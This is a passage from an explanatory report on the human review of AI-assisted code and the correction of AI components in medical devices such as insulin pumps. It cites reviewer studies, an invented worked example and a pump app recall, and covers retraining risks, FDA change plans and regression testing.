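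He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the researchers did not measure defects or incidents. The pump's wrong time stamp could go unnoticed for months, during which nobody would reverse the change. The company also had unusually generous AI budgets and did not make safety-critical products, so a device maker's experience could differ.

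Evidence from public software projects is mixed on how often people review AI-assisted changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain much of it. In another set of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person with AI help closed without explicit review.

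### How well reviewers find mistakes

Reviewers with enough time will still miss problems. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 29 developers produced 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. The researchers asked each developer to review three programs: one without help, one starting from a review by OpenAI's GPT-4, and one starting from a review that listed every planted problem. Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems both without help and with GPT-4's review. GPT-4's reviews had already identified 42% on average, so the developers added little to them. They tended to stay on the lines that GPT-4 had flagged.

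The researchers had prepared the complete reviews themselves and presented them as AI output. Developers who started from one of these usually reported all the problems. People can therefore make good use of an accurate AI review, but an incomplete one may draw their attention away from what it missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which appears to summarise the same experiment, adds that the AI reviews increased the number of minor problems people found but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time.

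Labelling code as AI-written may not make people more careful either. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing code. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some parts to an AI tool. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% in the more complex parts, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough inspection. The researchers did not measure how many faults participants found. The labels also included the supposed prompt, and 14 participants used it to understand or check the code, which is another reason to save prompts.

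Automation bias affects experts in other fields too. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with classifications supposedly suggested by an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group chose correctly less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

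Adding an AI reviewer helps with some mistakes more than others. In tests in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found five textbook programming errors in every run. It was much less consistent at finding errors that break a specialist rule, such as code that schedules aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles reach their limits, although either should be enough. Its detection rates for these errors ranged from 0% to 100%. An AI reviewer may need the specialist rule in writing, and so may a human reviewer from outside the field. AI comments also create work for developers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they checked whether such comments were valid.

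Two surveys for software vendors report more alarming results but deserve less weight, because both companies benefit if customers worry about AI-written code. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes New Relic's survey, which reported that AI-written code caused nearly twice as many critical problems in use as code people had written and reviewed. The article gives no sample size, and New Relic sells software for detecting such problems. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey for Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of failures.

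### A worked example of review under pressure

Suppose a device maker's engineers propose 200 changes a month, and 2% contain a serious defect. Reviewers catch 60% of those defects. The company then adopts AI coding tools, the number of changes doubles, and the same reviewers have half as much time for each one. Assume the defect rate stays at 2%, detection falls to 40%, and later tests catch none of the defects that reviewers miss. All these figures are invented.

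| Situation | Changes a month | Serious defects | Caught in review | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 200 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Twice the changes, detection still 60% | 400 | 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Twice the changes, detection down to 40% | 400 | 8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Three times as many serious defects get through, although a person still approves every change. To return to 1.6 missed defects a month, reviewers would have to catch 80% of the defects in half the time, or automated tests would have to catch two-thirds of those the reviewers miss. If the AI tools halved the defect rate to 1%, reviewers would miss 2.4 a month, still 50% more than before.

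The company could instead ask people to review only the quarter of changes that can affect a dose. With four times as long for each change, they might catch 70% of the defects in that quarter. This would catch more serious defects than a rushed review of everything only if that quarter contains more than 57% of them, because 70% of 57% is the 40% they were already catching. In an insulin pump, it probably does, but the company should check its past defects first.

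Requiring a person's approval is worthwhile for code that can injure someone, provided that the reviewer has time, knows what the code is required to do and can reject it. But it is a weak correction when it is the only response to an incident, because the faulty code has often already passed the same kind of check. Investigators should find out why the last reviewer missed the fault before they add another review.

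### Fixes for an AI component

If the AI makes recommendations while the system runs, the team can correct it in several ways. The table shows four of them applied to the insulin overdose.

| Fix | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Teach the model to recommend lower doses for patients with kidney failure | It may also change the doses for other patients |
| Hard limit outside the model | Block the 24-unit dose whatever the model recommends | It allows wrong doses below the limit |
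| Narrower use | Stop the model from making recommendations for patients with severe kidney failure | Staff must calculate their doses by hand |
| Rollback | Restore the previous version of the model | That version may have had the same gap in its training data |

The hard limit is the easiest of these to check, because it is a short piece of ordinary code that engineers can test thoroughly. If the limit for this patient is 12 units, it will block a dose of 24 but allow 11, even if she needs only 5. The limit also depends on her kidney result. If that is missing, the software should apply the lowest limit rather than the one for healthy kidneys. Some patients will need more than the limit allows, so a specialist must be able to override it. The hospital should count these overrides, because the limit is not much of a safeguard if staff override nine blocks out of ten.

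Narrowing the model's use is a strong action if the software enforces the restriction, but a weak one if it relies on an instruction in the manual. Its downside depends on how well the alternative works, since tired staff also make mistakes when they calculate doses by hand. For this overdose, a sensible plan would be to immediately stop the model from making recommendations for patients with severe kidney failure and add the hard limit for everyone. The manufacturer could then retrain the model without exposing patients to the same error.

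### How retraining can create new errors

Engineers can often correct one line of ordinary code without affecting the rest of the program. But a model calculates every patient's dose from the same weights, so training that changes its answer for one group can change its answers for others. Suppose the manufacturer adds 500 patients with kidney failure to the training data, and most of them are over 75. The model might learn to recommend less insulin for old people in general. It would then give the injured patient the right dose, but too little to an 80-year-old with healthy kidneys.

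An average score can hide this. Suppose the old version gives unsafe recommendations for 500 of 10,000 test patients, and the new one for 400. The new version may have corrected 250 of the old errors and introduced 150 new ones. The team should run both versions on the same patients, list everyone whose recommendation went from safe to unsafe, and have clinicians judge how serious each new error is. If the 150 new errors could be fatal and the 250 corrected ones were mild, the update has made the system more dangerous.

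The team should also test the new version on more than the patient from the incident, particularly if her data were used in the retraining, because the model may have learned her case without learning the general rule. The tests should vary her age, weight and kidney function, and include other real patients whose data were not used to train the model. The hospital can also run the new version in the background for a few weeks without showing its recommendations to staff, and compare them with the doses that patients received.

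In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for certain updates in advance. Under the FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices, first published in December 2024, a plan should contain a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without submitting a new application.

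For the dosing model, a plan might let the manufacturer release a version retrained on more patients only if it does not increase unsafe doses in any listed age group or at any listed level of kidney function. Adding a new kind of input, such as nurses' notes, would probably require a new application unless the plan covered it. A plan written before the incident may lack a test for the patients who came to harm, so the team should check this before relying on it. Since an update that corrects a danger can count as a recall, the manufacturer may have to report it to the FDA even if the plan allows it.

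### Tandem's two corrections

The 2024 recall of an insulin pump app shows why releasing a correction is not enough. Tandem Diabetes Care's t:connect app for iPhones displays information from the company's t:slim X2 pump and gives the wearer some control over it. The FDA notice, *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, describes a software problem and does not mention AI. Version 2.7, released on 12 February, could crash and restart repeatedly. The extra Bluetooth communication from each restart drained the pump's battery. If the pump shut down, the wearer stopped receiving insulin.

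Tandem began the recall on 18 March. It covered 85,863 copies of the app in the United States, and the FDA placed it in the most serious class. On 26 March, Tandem told users to install version 2.7.1, watch the pump's battery and carry backup supplies. By 15 April the FDA knew of 224 reported injuries and no deaths.

In August, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) announced that the first correction, version 2.7.1, had not stopped some customers' batteries from draining quickly. The company counted 107 confirmed adverse events and two hospitalisations. That total is lower than the FDA's earlier one, probably because it leaves out unconfirmed reports. Tandem released version 2.8.2 to correct the remaining problem on 20 August, about five months after the recall began.

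The two notices do not explain why the first correction fell short, but they show that correcting a known software fault does not necessarily prevent the harm. Testing that the app no longer crashes would not establish that pump batteries last as long as they should, because something else in the app might also drain them. The app can upload data from the pump, so a manufacturer could compare battery life before the faulty version, during its use and after the correction. Advice to charge the pump and carry supplies was useful in the meantime, but it was a weak safeguard because wearers had to remember it, including before they went to sleep.

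### Turning the incident into a test

A regression test checks that an old fault has not come back. For the hypothetical insulin pump, engineers would give the software a glucose reading of 14, disconnect the sensor for two hours, reconnect it, and check that the pump does not use the old reading. They should run the test on the faulty version first. If the faulty version passes, the test does not reproduce the failure, and a pass by the new version is little evidence that the fix works.

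The engineers should then vary the conditions, for example with gaps of 14, 15 and 16 minutes, several disconnections in a row, and a gap during which the clocks change. If an AI model wrote the correction, someone else should write these tests from the requirement, so that one misunderstanding does not affect both the correction and the tests. The tests should run automatically before every release, because a later change could bring the fault back.

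### Setting a measure and a date

A regression test checks the software, but a hospital also needs to know whether patients are safer. RCA2 calls for at least one measure for each corrective action, with an expected result, a date for checking it, and one named person responsible. It separates process measures, which show whether people carried out the action, from outcome measures, which show whether the action worked.

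For the dosing model, a process measure could be whether the hard limit is active on every ward by 1 June. An outcome measure could be whether dangerously low glucose among patients with kidney failure falls from 12 cases per 1,000 patient-days to 4 or fewer by the end of the year. The hospital should count these cases from laboratory results rather than staff reports, because staff who believe the problem is over may stop looking for it. It should also track dangerously high glucose, which could rise if the limit blocks doses that patients need.

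The American Society for Health Care Risk Management's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025) recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final review meeting and checks to confirm that staff have kept to the plan for 12 to 18 months. The long period matters for checklists and training, which people may gradually forget. Software can also lose a safeguard, for example when a technician replaces a server and leaves a limit switched off.

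### How much use is enough

A month without a failure after a correction may mean only that the failure is rare. By the replay formula given earlier, a team needs about 30,000 uses without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. If one failure occurs during that period, the team needs about 47,000 uses in total to show the same thing, and it should investigate the failure before it continues counting.

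A test of the fix should count only uses that could trigger the failure. The invented company has 20,000 insulin pumps in use, so it collects 30,000 days of use in a day and a half. But the fault appears only when a sensor reconnects after a long gap. If that happens once in every 50 days of use, the company sees 400 such gaps a day and needs 75 days to collect 30,000 of them. An early check would take only a day and a half. The logs showed one wrong dose per 10,000 days of use, or one per 200 gaps, so about 600 gaps without a wrong dose would be good evidence that the rate had fallen.

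These calculations assume that the company would notice every wrong dose. If it relies on complaints and hears about only one wrong dose in ten, 30,000 gaps without a complaint show only that the failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 gaps. At 400 gaps a day, that could still mean almost three wrong doses a week. If the pump records the age of each glucose reading it uses, engineers can find unreported wrong doses in the logs.
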